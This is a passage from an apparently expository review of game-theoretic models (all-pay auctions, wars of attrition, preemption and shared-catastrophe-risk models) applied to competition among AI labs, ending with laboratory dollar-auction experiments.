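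The all-pay auction supports only part of this defence. Two equal bidders for a trillion-dollar prize will spend a trillion dollars between them on average. If the prize doubles, so do the bids, and expected profit stays at zero. A huge prize can therefore explain huge spending, but it gives investors no reason to expect more than a normal return on their capital. To expect more, a company needs an advantage over its rivals. Investors who back every contender equally can expect no profit beyond that normal return, even though one of their companies may do very well.

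Spending can also be rational for each company and still excessive overall. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) uses data from company accounts and disclosed deals to model companies competing for a few dominant positions. Investment is about 1.5 times the socially efficient level in the model, and around three times that level when customers respond less to lower prices. These estimates depend on the model, and they measure waste to society, so they don't imply that the companies will lose money. BIS uses a contest model to estimate the sector's own surplus, which shrinks as spending rises and could turn negative if AI disappoints.

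The defence also holds only if the winner takes nearly everything, which is doubtful. The economist Jason Furman thinks being first will probably matter only in some areas (reported in Sweet 2026, *Who'll win AI race?*). *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that winning the AI race does not guarantee any economic, social or military benefit. If the winner gets $100 and the runner-up gets $40, two equal bidders compete only for the $60 difference. Together they spend $60 on average, and each expects to come out $40 ahead. So if the winner doesn't take everything, the theory justifies less spending but predicts higher profits.

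The prediction of zero average profit is hard to test on a single race, because large losses are common even when everyone bids rationally. BIS compares the AI boom with the canal and railway manias, the 1920s and the dotcom boom, when real breakthroughs attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify. These booms were chosen from those that ended in busts, so they can't show whether companies in such races usually overbid without also counting the booms that paid off.

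## Wars of attrition: who quits and when

In an all-pay auction, no sensible bidder plans to spend more than the prize is worth to it. In a war of attrition, rivals can end up spending more than that, because they decide day by day whether to continue and each time consider only the cost of the next day.

### The quitting rate

Suppose the prize is worth *V* to each of two rivals, and staying in costs each of them *c* a day. Let *h* be B's hazard rate, the probability per day that B quits given that it hasn't quit yet. If A stays in for another day, it pays *c* and has a probability *h* of winning *V*. A is indifferent between staying and quitting when *hV* = *c*, so

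*h* = *c*/*V*.

If B quit more often than this, A would certainly stay, and if B quit less often, A would leave at once. The same argument with the roles reversed gives A's quitting rate.

With a prize *V* of $100 and a cost *c* of $1 a day, each rival has a 1% chance of quitting each day. The chance that either quits is about 2% a day, so the war lasts 50 days on average, or *V*/(2*c*). Each rival spends $50 on average, so together they spend the whole value of the prize and neither expects to gain anything. The war has a 13.5% chance (*e*⁻²) of lasting more than 100 days, in which case each rival, including the winner, spends more than the prize is worth. The winner of Ødegaard and Zheng's dollar auction overpays almost exactly as often, because their auction turns into this game as the raises become very small.

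| Two equal rivals, $100 prize | All-pay auction | War of attrition |
|---|---|---|
| Average total spending | $100 | $100 |
| Chance that the total exceeds $100 | 50% | 37% |
| Chance that the total exceeds $200 | 0% | 13.5% |
| Most that one rival can spend | $100 | no limit |

The averages match, but the war of attrition has many short, cheap contests and a few ruinous ones. A rival can plan to hold out for 300 days because it stops paying as soon as the other quits. Krishna and Morgan find the same difference when bidders have private information. As a bidder's estimate of the prize approaches the highest possible value, its bid grows without limit in a war of attrition but stays below the value of the prize in an all-pay auction.

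The derivation comes from biology. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) studied contests in which animals display without touching and the one that continues longer wins. He looked for a strategy that rare variants could not displace once a whole population had adopted it. No fixed length of display qualifies, because if every animal displayed for 30 seconds, one that displayed for 31 would always win. The stable strategy is the random one above. Bishop and Cannings later extended the analysis to more general rewards and costs.

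An expected gain of zero seemed odd, since animals that spent as much energy fighting for food as they got from eating it would starve. Maynard Smith answered that *V* is only the difference between winning and losing. A bird that loses a territory, for example, can usually find a poorer one elsewhere. He also predicted that contestants would give no sign of how much longer they meant to continue, because a rival who knew that the other was about to quit would wait. Observations of Siamese fighting fish agreed fairly well with this account. Fights varied greatly in length, and the eventual loser behaved much like the winner until near the end. If AI labs behave similarly, a lab's confident public statements reveal little about how close it is to giving up.

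### What a long fight shows

As in Ødegaard and Zheng's dollar auction, past spending does not change the quitting rate. Even after each rival has spent $300 on a $100 prize, the war will last another 50 days on average. A long fight alone is therefore not evidence of a sunk-cost error, which would make rivals less willing to quit as their past spending rose.

*The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) allows costs and prizes to change over time. Each side's quitting rate then equals the speed at which the rival's payoff from quitting falls, divided by what the rival would gain if the other side quit first. If the daily cost of staying in rises from $1 to $2 for both rivals while the prize remains $100, both quitting rates double. So as the cost of staying at the AI frontier rises, labs should quit at a higher rate unless the prize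 grows as well. Past spending can still matter if it has bought something useful. A lab that has already paid for its data centre faces a lower cost of continuing than one that hasn't, and it can rationally take that into account.

### Equilibria in which one side quits at once

The same war also has much cheaper equilibria. As in the dollar auction without limits, one side may always stay while the other leaves at once, so the side that stays spends nothing. Hendricks and colleagues show that a continuum of equilibria lies in between. For example, B might quit at the start with a probability of 60%, after which both sides quit at 1% a day if the war goes on. A then expects to gain $60 and B nothing, and average total spending falls from $100 to $40. At most one side can have a chance of quitting at the start, because if both did, each would prefer to wait a moment and see whether the other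 had quit.

These equilibria are peculiar to wars of attrition. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information* (Amann and Leininger, 1996) proves that a class of two-player all-pay auctions has only one equilibrium. In those auctions, bidding higher costs a bidder more even when the rival gives up, so the bidder can't threaten to bid without limit for free. The same is true of a lab that signs long contracts for computing power, since it will owe the money even if its rivals leave.

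A shared convention can settle which side gives way, even if the convention is unrelated to strength. Maynard Smith cites an experiment by Hans Kummer with hamadryas baboons. Kummer left a male and a female together for 15 minutes while a second male watched, then let the second male in, and he avoided a fight. When Kummer swapped the males' roles and used another female, the first arrival again kept her, so the outcome did not depend on which male was stronger. AI labs have no equally obvious convention. They might adopt the rule that the leader stays in, but they would have to agree on who was leading.

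A fixed end date can also narrow the possibilities. Hendricks and colleagues find that in most economic applications with such a date, random quitting remains possible only if both sides would become unwilling to quit at exactly the same moment, which is unlikely unless they are identical.

### Private information about strength

Companies usually know their own costs better than their rivals'. In Fudenberg and Tirole's *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (1986), each of two firms knows only its own cost of staying in the market. Each firm becomes more pessimistic the longer its rival stays, since a high-cost rival would probably have left already. *Estimating a War of Attrition* (Takahashi, 2013) adapts their model to American cinemas.

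Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, work out an example with private valuations of the prize. Suppose each rival's valuation is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100, and staying in costs $1 a day. In the symmetric equilibrium, a rival that values the prize at a fraction *v* of $100 plans to hold out for

100 × (−*v* − ln(1 − *v*))

days, where "ln" is the natural logarithm. That is 19 days for a valuation of $50, 81 days for $80 and 205 days for $95. The rival with the lower valuation always leaves first. Together they spend about $33 on average, whereas two rivals who both knew that the prize was worth $50 to each of them would spend $50. Private information saves money here because the weaker side often drops out early.

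Private information also makes quitting rarer as spending mounts, because the less determined rivals leave first. On day 19, the least determined rival still in the war values the prize at $50, and each rival's quitting rate is 2% a day. By day 81 the rate has fallen to 1.25%. Quitting would also become rarer if the rivals were honouring sunk costs, so anyone testing for that error would have to separate the effect of past spending from differences in determination.

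### A reputation for never quitting

Private information alone does not remove the extra equilibria. Nalebuff and Riley find a continuum of equilibria in which one group of contestants is aggressive and the other passive, even though both value the prize equally on average. But if there is any chance that a contestant will never quit, only one equilibrium remains. Kreps and Wilson used a similar idea in their 1982 model of two firms fighting over a market. Ordinary firms have a reason to imitate a stubborn one, and the longer a firm fights, the more likely it seems to be stubborn.

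A small difference in reputation can decide most contests. In the earlier example with a $100 prize and a $1 daily cost, suppose there is a 5% chance that A will never quit and a 1% chance that B never will. An ordinary rival, meaning one that is willing to quit, leaves as soon as it is certain that the other side is stubborn. In equilibrium, both sides must therefore reach certainty on the same day. If each side quit at a rate of 1% a day, B would be certain about A after 300 days, but A would need 461 days to be certain about B. B makes up the difference by quitting at the very start with a probability of 80%. If B stays, the chance that it is stubborn rises from 1% to 5%, matching A's.

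The same reasoning applies to differences in strength. Suppose each side has a 1% chance of being stubborn, but A values the prize at $200 and B at $100. In the random phase A has to quit twice as fast as B, the same oddity that Dekel and colleagues found in the dollar auction with minimum raises. By holding out, A would therefore prove itself stubborn much sooner than B would, so B must quit at the start with a probability of 90%. If the chance of stubbornness is only one in 10,000, that probability rises to 99%. The weaker side nearly always gives way at the start, so the two sides rarely reach the phase in which the stronger one quits faster.

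Myatt finds that when valuations are private and the chance of a never-quitting rival becomes vanishingly small, the side that seems weaker almost always leaves at once, even if it values the prize more. The fight can still be long if the two sides look nearly equal or if the chance of a never-quitting rival isn't tiny. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) shows that the symmetric equilibrium is selected when both sides' strengths come from the same distribution. Myatt points out that because the side that seems weaker tends to leave, contestants have a reason to invest in appearing to value the prize highly. This is one reason to discount a lab's claims about how much it expects to earn from AGI.

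*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) studies negotiators who may be completely inflexible in their demands. The model becomes a war of attrition with a single equilibrium, in which agreement comes late, but the delay disappears as the chance of inflexibility falls to zero. The negotiators also choose what to demand, whereas rivals for an indivisible prize can only stay in or quit.

A rival that never quits can be acting rationally. Fudenberg and Tirole's model allows for firms that can make a profit even if their competitor stays forever. A large technology company that earns enough from AI in its existing products might be in that position, and an independent lab would then gain nothing by trying to outlast it. Fudenberg and Koh's model of AI firms that share a risk of disaster also includes the possibility that a rival never stops.

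### More than two rivals

When a market has more firms than it can hold, most of the excess may leave at once. In *The Generalized War of Attrition*, Bulow and Klemperer (1998) consider a market with room for *N* firms. If firms stop paying when they leave, the lowest-value firms leave immediately until *N* + 1 remain. With seven labs in a market with room for two, four would leave immediately and the other three would fight over the two places.

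Suppose three firms want a single place. The weakest leaves immediately, because even if it outlasted one rival, it would be the weaker firm in a two-way war and would expect to gain nothing. In the three-way dollar auction, by contrast, a bidder has a reason to stay because it can sit out and return. Bulow and Klemperer also find that the immediate exit disappears if quitting doesn't stop the losses. For example, companies backing rival technical standards may all lose money until the industry settles on one, including those that have already given up on their own. In that case, the number of rivals doesn't affect when each firm gives up.

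A war of attrition can also decide who pays for something that benefits everyone. *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (Li, 2023) models a game that ends when one player bears the cost of a public good. At most one player has a chance of doing so at the very start, and some of the others may not consider it until later. Being known to value the good highly is a disadvantage, because the other players expect that player to provide it and wait longer, so that player provides it sooner. A lab known for its concern about safety might likewise end up paying for safety research that all the labs can use.

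### Why the larger firm may leave first

Size does not always help a firm outlast its rivals. Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985), in *Exit*, study a shrinking market in which each firm must either run its whole plant or close it. If the firms have equal unit costs, the largest leaves first.

Suppose the market can no longer support both a large and a small plant. Alone, the large plant could stay profitable for three more years and the small one for five. The large firm would therefore leave after three years even without a competitor, giving the small firm two years of profit. Shortly before that point, the small firm will accept losses to get that profit, and the large firm, knowing this, has no reason to wait. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the large firm leaves as soon as the two plants become unprofitable together.

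Economies of scale can reverse the order of exit, although Ghemawat and Nalebuff's examples suggest that the large firm might need a surprisingly big cost advantage. In *The Devolution of Declining Industries*, Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1990) show that if firms can reduce their capacity gradually, the large ones shrink first until they are the size of their rivals. The result also depends on the form of the costs, and *Essays on exit* finds cases in which the small firm leaves first. These results suggest that the largest builder of data centres isn't necessarily the safest in a slump, but they don't predict who will leave AI while demand is growing.

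### When moving first pays

In a war of attrition, each side wants the other to quit first, whereas in a preemption game each side wants to move before the other. Stańczak and Struski (2026), in *A Reverse War of Attrition*, name a 1985 paper by Fudenberg and Tirole as the standard model of preemption, in which the advantage of leading pushes firms to adopt a technology earlier.

For example, suppose the first company to launch a product earns $100 and the second earns nothing. Launching costs $150 today, and the cost falls by a dollar a day. A company without a rival could wait for a cheaper launch. With two companies, one launches on day 50, as soon as it can break even, because if it waited for a profit the other would launch first. Competition has again eliminated the gain from winning, this time by making the winner launch early.

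AI development could resemble a preemption race or a war of attrition, because a lab has to decide both when to release a model and how long to keep competing. Labs are more likely to race if a short lead gives a lasting advantage, and more likely to wait if imitation is cheap. In Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel's *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (2014), two firms may race to enter a growing market or wait for each other, depending partly on the costs of innovation and imitation. Waiting is more likely when demand is very uncertain. If several labs are losing money in a market that can't support them all, their decisions about whether to stay form a war of attrition, even if they race to release each new model.

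Preemption can also come before a war of attrition. Hendricks and colleagues describe a model of technology adoption in which firms first have a reason to preempt each other and later prefer to follow. Danger can produce a similar switch in AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to AGI as preemption, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can reach a point where each would rather stop second.

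Waiting may be profitable. Stańczak and Struski model firms that earn money while they wait, and may earn more once their rival has moved, but pay a penalty for moving last. Their main example is two shops selling old stock at the old price after wholesale costs have risen. A lab that profits from its existing models while postponing a replacement is in a similar position, and has less reason to quit than a rival that is losing money.

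In the basic war of attrition, a player wins by outlasting its rivals and gains nothing by spending faster. A lab that speeds up its spending to release a model before its competitors is therefore behaving more like a player in a preemption game or an all-pay auction than one in a war of attrition.

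## Models of AI rivals who share the risk of disaster

In the three classic games, a bidder can lose no more than it has bid. An AI lab may also put its rivals at risk, because a catastrophe at one lab could ruin them all. This shared danger gives every lab a reason to slow down, but the reason may not be strong enough, because a lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of its better chance of winning and bears only part of the added risk.

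Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). Several teams race to build the first AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Suppose there are two teams, each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to one, and each thinks its rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows anyone's capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If each of the two teams instead thinks its rival's success would be half as good as its own, neither takes any risk. Information makes this race more dangerous. The risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams know their own capabilities,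 and it is also 67% if they know each other's. A team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has more reason to cut safety.

Each team in this model chooses only once, so it can't respond when a rival slows down. More recent models add time.

### Where two firms stop if each can see the other

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh ask why firms with such preferences might still fail to stop. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop for good. The hazard rate of a disaster depends only on the more advanced firm's technology and drops to zero once both have stopped. Each firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's.

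A firm deciding whether to continue development compares the growth in its profits with the risk of disaster. If another month would permanently raise its profits by 3% but has a 2% chance of permanently ending them, the firm continues. Once the risk exceeds the gain, it prefers that all the firms stop together.

Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, development must end between a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit is where a monopolist (a firm whose rival never got past the starting point) would stop. Rivalry can't end development earlier, because in this model a more advanced rival never makes a firm's own progress less worthwhile.

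The ceiling is where a firm would stop if it assumed its rival's technology would stay at its current level. Such a firm is too optimistic, because it expects each step to put it ahead when its rival is taking the same step. Even so, the danger eventually becomes too great for it to continue. At that point either firm can end the race by stopping, because the other will see that its rival's technology really has stopped advancing and will stop too.

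In their leading example, the firms compete for shares of a market and the ceiling is

(1/*k*) ln((*b* + *g*/2) / *h*).

Here *h* is the initial hazard rate, and *k* is the rate at which it grows as the technology advances. A firm's own progress enlarges the prize at rate *b*, and *g* measures how strongly a lead increases the firm's share of the prize. A firm level with its rival would gain at rate *g*/2 by pulling ahead. If *h* is at least *b* + *g*/2, the ceiling is zero.

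This example uses *b* = 0.3, *k* = 0.4 and *h* = 0.2, with time measured in years. If *g* = 0, the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, and the ceiling is about 1.0 years. If *g* = 1, a firm with a one-year lead gets 73% of the market, and the ceiling is about 3.5 years. The chance of a disaster before the firms reach the ceiling is 22% if *g* = 0 and 78% if *g* = 1.

If the two firms could agree on a common stopping date, they would choose 1.0 years in both cases, because a lead can't raise both their shares. The other 2.5 years are overbidding, meaning racing beyond the date they would jointly choose. The floor for *g* = 1 is about 1.9 years, so the firms could stop before the ceiling, but Fudenberg and Koh compute an equilibrium in which both race until they reach it. When a lead matters even more, with *g* above about 1.8, one firm in that equilibrium stops before the other,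 and both stop short of the ceiling.

A more dangerous technology can make a disaster less likely. Raising *h* from 0.2 to 0.5 in the second case lowers the ceiling to 1.2 years, and the chance of a disaster before the ceiling is reached falls from 78% to 53%. The risk falls only because both firms know how dangerous the technology is.

### When a firm learns late that its rival has stopped

The ceiling depends on each firm seeing the other stop. Fudenberg and Koh next add a detection lag, the time between a firm stopping and its rival learning of it. During the lag, the stopped firm's technology stands still while its rival keeps taking its customers, and the disaster can still happen. Each firm would therefore rather stop second, which turns the game past the ceiling into a war of attrition.

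In one of their examples, the technology is so dangerous that both firms would like to stop together immediately. A firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate of 50% a year and lowers its rival's at 25%. The firms discount future profits at 10% a year, and racing leads to disaster after one year on average. Measured in years of current profit, each firm gets

- 10 if both stop now,
- 1.18 if both race until disaster strikes,
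- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never finds out.

A firm that expects its rival to race until it hears of a stop is choosing between a certain 1.18 and a gamble on stopping first. The gamble pays if the rate of detection is above

*ru* / (*h* − *u* + *w*),

where *r* is the discount rate, *u* the rate at which a firm's progress raises its own profits, *w* the rate at which that progress lowers its rival's, and *h* the hazard rate. With these numbers the threshold is 1/15. So if the average lag is longer than 15 years, racing forever sustains itself: neither firm gains by stopping alone, and the disaster is certain to come. There are other equilibria in which both stop, but nothing guarantees that the firms will reach one.

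With an average lag of 15 years, the rival has only about a 6% chance of learning about the stop before a disaster, but so much depends on stopping that even this small chance justifies it. Less patient firms need the rival to learn sooner. At a discount rate of 30%, racing forever sustains itself once the average lag exceeds five years. These inputs are illustrative, so neither the 15-year nor the five-year lag is an estimate of how much delay real labs could tolerate.

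Even when the lag is short enough to rule out racing forever, the firms may overshoot the ceiling while each waits for the other to stop. They won't hold out for many months, though. If the average lag is a month, a firm gains about 0.6 years of profit by stopping second instead of first, but it loses about the same amount for every month that both keep racing. If the lag falls to a week, the advantage of stopping second shrinks in proportion, and so does the time it is worth waiting.

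Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with fast enough detection, the average overshoot is of the same order as the average lag, though this allows the overshoot to be many times longer. For this example, with an average lag of a week, their bound guarantees only that the overshoot averages less than six months.

### A rival that may never stop

As in the ordinary war of attrition, the outcome changes if one side might never quit. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be a type that keeps racing whatever happens. A firm's trust in its rival is the probability it assigns to the rival being willing to stop. With the same numbers as before and an average lag of two years, there are three regions.

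| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What willing firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Race until disaster strikes |
| 9% to 17% | Either stop at once or race until disaster strikes |
| Above 17% | Can stop at once, and are unlikely to race forever |

When trust is low, no willing firm will risk stopping, because its rival is too likely to keep racing. When trust is moderate, a firm will stop if it expects a willing rival to stop at the same moment, but it won't go first. When trust is high, stopping first is worth the risk, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, although the firms may still wait too long for each other. At 50% trust, for example, the chance that two willing firms never stop is at most 4.4%. But if one firm is in fact unwilling to stop, the disaster will happen however much the other trusts it.

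The thresholds are low because disaster comes so quickly in this example that even a small chance of avoiding it is valuable. If the hazard rate is 0.6 a year instead of 1, the middle region disappears, and the firms are certain to race until disaster unless each thinks the other is at least 38% likely to be willing.

Faster detection can make matters worse before it makes them better. Suppose trust is 8% and the hazard rate is again 1.

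- With an average lag of three years, the firms are in the middle region, so they might stop together. A firm could wait for proof that its rival has stopped, but the proof would probably come too late.
- With a lag of one year, waiting for proof is cheap enough to be tempting. Each firm waits, neither stops, and disaster is certain.
- With a lag of one month, a firm can afford to stop first, because a willing rival will soon find out and follow.

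How worrying this is depends on how often firms would be in such a position. In the example, faster detection does harm only if trust is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster detection moves the firms straight from the middle region to the high one. Below about 5%, stopping isn't worthwhile however fast detection is.

### Firms that can slow down and speed up again

A lab can usually resume development after a pause, which the model above rules out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published by the same two economists in September 2026, lets firms choose any speed, from a full pause to full speed, and change it at any time. Safety, which includes both alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety.

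Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A firm that races advances as fast as it can, whatever its rival does. Under pacing, the leading firm lets the other catch up, and then both advance exactly as fast as safety does. A leader that is already far ahead of safety may prefer to keep racing, because it would lose too much growth by waiting and the systems it has already built would stay dangerous during a pause.

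Suppose that safety advances at half the firms' top speed. A firm moving at top speed raises its own profits by 30% a year and lowers its rival's by 20%, and both firms discount at 20%. The hazard rate is zero while the firms stay level with safety, and constant once they are ahead of it. Two firms that are level with safety and with each other then face three possibilities.

- **Below 5% a year**, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
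- **Between 5% and 15%**, both are equilibria.
- **Above 15%**, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The two thresholds come from what a firm gives up by going at half speed. If both firms slow down, each gives up half of its net growth of 10% a year, so a hazard rate of 5% is enough to make slowing down worthwhile. A firm that slows down alone gives up half of 30%, so it needs a hazard rate of 15%. Between 5% and 15%, both firms would rather slow down together, but neither wants to slow down if the other is certain to race. The loss from trying to slow down may be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race ends up only 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

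Firms can also support pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks the arrangement. Below the upper threshold, this threat works only if joint pacing is better for both firms than joint racing, so it doesn't help when the hazard is low. Faster progress in safety helps because it lets the firms pace at a higher speed, so they give up less by not racing.

A firm that has promised to pace can race in secret until rivals can see its unreleased models, so the length of that lag also matters. With the numbers above, pacing can't survive any lag if the hazard rate is below 5% a year. It can survive a lag of up to about eight months at 6%, four years at 10%, and any length at 15% or more. A short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't ensure it, since racing remains an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the lag by reporting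 on unreleased models.

Faster detection never makes pacing harder to sustain in this model. This is consistent with the earlier result, which involves a different kind of news. Here the firms are watching for a rival that secretly speeds up, and catching it sooner makes cheating less attractive. In the model with irreversible stopping, they are waiting to hear that a rival has stopped, and quicker news can encourage them to wait. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines an agreement between states, where the danger is again a secret advance, and finds that the monitoring required rises over time as each country has less time to respond.

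### How much of the speed comes from the contest

A lab has two reasons to go faster than the labs would choose together. It may win the prize from its rivals, and it bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. Gan tries to measure the two separately in the model that gave 18 months for three racing labs and 69 under a common rule. Delay is useful in this model because safety knowledge builds up in the meantime. Without this, going slower would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

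Gan asks how much another month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard (the hazard rate summed over the whole period) before a lab will accept the delay. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough to make up for getting the profits a month later. A racing lab requires about 8.3 points. It needs the same 0.25 for the later profits, another 0.5 because it counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and the remaining 7.5 to make up for a worse chance of winning the prize.

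Removing one or both of the reasons for extra speed gives four cases.

| What the labs take into account | Computing power used for capability research | Duration | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contest, and a third of the risk they each create | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The contest, and all of the risk they each create | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, and a third of the risk they each create | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
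| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest explains more of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if it is removed before the other reason. Removing it first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the gap. Removing it second lowers the risk from 33% to 6%, or 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%, but it falls to 44% if full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%. The two reasons strengthen each other, so neither alone would produce a speed close to the racing speed.

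The common rule in this comparison nearly stops capability research by giving it only 0.06% of computing power, though growth in computing power later makes up for some of the lost time. If the rule could delay the result by no more than a year, the best share would be 7.7%, and the risk would still be 47%. A modest agreement would therefore achieve much less than the comparison between 18 and 69 months suggests.

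Restraint by only one lab achieves even less. If a single lab cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this reduction is about 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. But if the prize for winning is small compared with what every surviving lab earns whether or not it wins, a little restraint by one lab makes the others speed up slightly.

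Racing also offsets part of the benefit of better safety research. If safety research produced knowledge 25% faster and the labs kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the racing labs would raise their capability research from 50% to 61% of computing power, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

Gan's most unusual result is that open source could slow the labs without any agreement on speed. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also bring forward every lab's success and raise every lab's risk in the same proportion, so the lab would weigh the two as a common rule does and slow to the same pace. Real releases come late and leave things out, which brings back part of the contest, and Gan notes that foreign rivals could also use the findings. The model's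 catastrophe is developers losing control of AI, so it leaves out the danger that open publication might help people who want to misuse it.

The scenario behind these results (18 months, 75% risk and three companies) comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that the prize makes up half of what the labs stand to gain, that computing power doubles every six months and that racing labs devote half of it to capability research. Gan then sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The contest's large role is therefore partly built in, because the other forces explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 points and the contest has to account for the rest. No contest strength produces that share if the period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, or if the full-speed risk is below about 12%.

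### More firms and more resources

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also model firms that choose once between speed and safety, but their firms have limited resources to divide between the two. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

Dziuda, one of the three, explains in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) why firms in the model may race even when reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This differs from a dollar auction, where someone who doesn't bid loses nothing.

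Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few, they may put enough of the extra resources into safety to reduce the risk. Above the critical number at which AGI stops being worth having, extra resources increase the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger when there are few labs and reduce it when there are many.

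In Gan's model, the risk of disaster also rises with the number of labs. Two labs use 11% of their computing power for capability research and face a 53% risk, while four use 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% risk. Gan assumes here that adding a lab doesn't by itself add danger. If each lab does bring its own hazard, individual labs may race less hard when there are more of them, but the total risk still rises as the number of labs grows from one to five in every case Gan computes.

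### Which conclusions survive different assumptions

The models differ most in what happens when development stops. In Fudenberg and Koh's first model, stopping ends the danger completely and the firms keep their profits. In their second, and in Gan's, existing systems remain dangerous, so slowing down helps only because safety catches up. If these two models are closer to the truth, a pause in which nobody does safety research would achieve little. None of the models treats development costs as a bid that a lab might regret, so they can't be used to judge whether companies are spending too much money. They are mainly about rivals racing faster or further than they would jointly choose.

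The models largely agree that rivals go too far because being ahead is valuable, and that most of the excess disappears when it is not. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that don't care who wins take no risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's market example, the ceiling falls to the jointly chosen date when a lead doesn't affect market shares. In their second model, the region where firms could get stuck racing disappears if one firm's progress doesn't hurt the other. In Gan's model, removing the contest moves labs most of the way to the common rule. This is the best-supported conclusion of the group because it holds whether firms choose once, stop forever or adjust their speed every day.

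The finding that more rivals increase the danger is nearly as robust, although both of Fudenberg and Koh's main models have only two firms. Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals.

Other conclusions depend on the model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race ends if one firm visibly stops at the ceiling. In Gan's model, other labs respond partially when one stops. Stopping is useless against a rival that has settled on racing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to go slower makes competitors slow down too. Better safety research makes labs race faster in Gan's model, but it makes pacing easier in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where it raises the speed at which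 firms can advance without risk.

Transparency also has mixed effects. Knowing how capable their rivals are can make the teams in Armstrong's model more reckless, while learning quickly about rivals' secret development helps firms keep to a slower pace. Requiring labs to be more open would have some of both effects, so the overall result would depend on which facts they had to reveal.

The rivals in Armstrong's model, Gan's model and both of Fudenberg and Koh's models also know how large the risk is and agree about it, whereas real labs disagree. A lab that thought the danger much smaller than its rivals did would want to continue after they wanted to stop, and the rivals would have trouble telling it apart from a firm that never stops. In Fudenberg and Koh's low-trust region, the suspicion that a rival will never stop is enough on its own to keep everyone racing.

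## Laboratory experiments on bidding and quitting

All these models assume that rivals work out their best move and expect each other to do the same. When real people play the games for money in experiments, they overbid in dollar auctions and in most sealed all-pay auctions, but in wars of attrition they usually quit at about the predicted time or earlier.

### Dollar auctions

The most famous results come from classroom demonstrations. *The Dollar Auction Game* (Morone, Nuzzo and Caferra, 2016) recounts how J. Keith Murnighan auctioned a $20 bill to a class of seventy, and the last two bidders kept raising their bids until one of them paid $54. In another class the winner paid $2,000. Murnighan titled his article "A Very Extreme Case of the Dollar Auction", and teachers are more likely to write up such a case than one where the bidding stops at $3. These reports therefore show how high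 bidding can go, but not how often it goes that high.

Morone and colleagues ran a controlled version in Bari with 48 people. Sixteen played alone and 32 played in teams of two, giving eight pairs of opponents in each condition. Each pair of opponents played ten auctions for one euro, with 30 seconds to answer a bid. Payment depended on one auction picked at random. The averages below are calculated from the paper's list of every final bid.

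| | Individuals | Teams of two |
|---|---|---|
| Average total of both bids, auctions 1–5 | €2.05 | €1.33 |
| Average total of both bids, auctions 6–10 | €1.39 | €1.09 |
| Auctions in which the winner bid over €1 | 26 of 80 | 18 of 80 |

In every equilibrium that Ødegaard and Zheng found for two bidders, expected total payments are at most the value of the prize. The individuals in Bari spent well over that even in the later auctions, so they were overbidding even by this generous standard. Excluding one pair that bid €6.00 and €5.90 in their second auction, the other individuals still averaged €1.57 over the ten auctions. One participant explained that after bids of 90 cents and a euro, it was better to bid €1.10 and lose 10 cents than to quit and lose 90. This is exactly the reasoning in Shubik's paradox, including the assumption that the rival will then quit.

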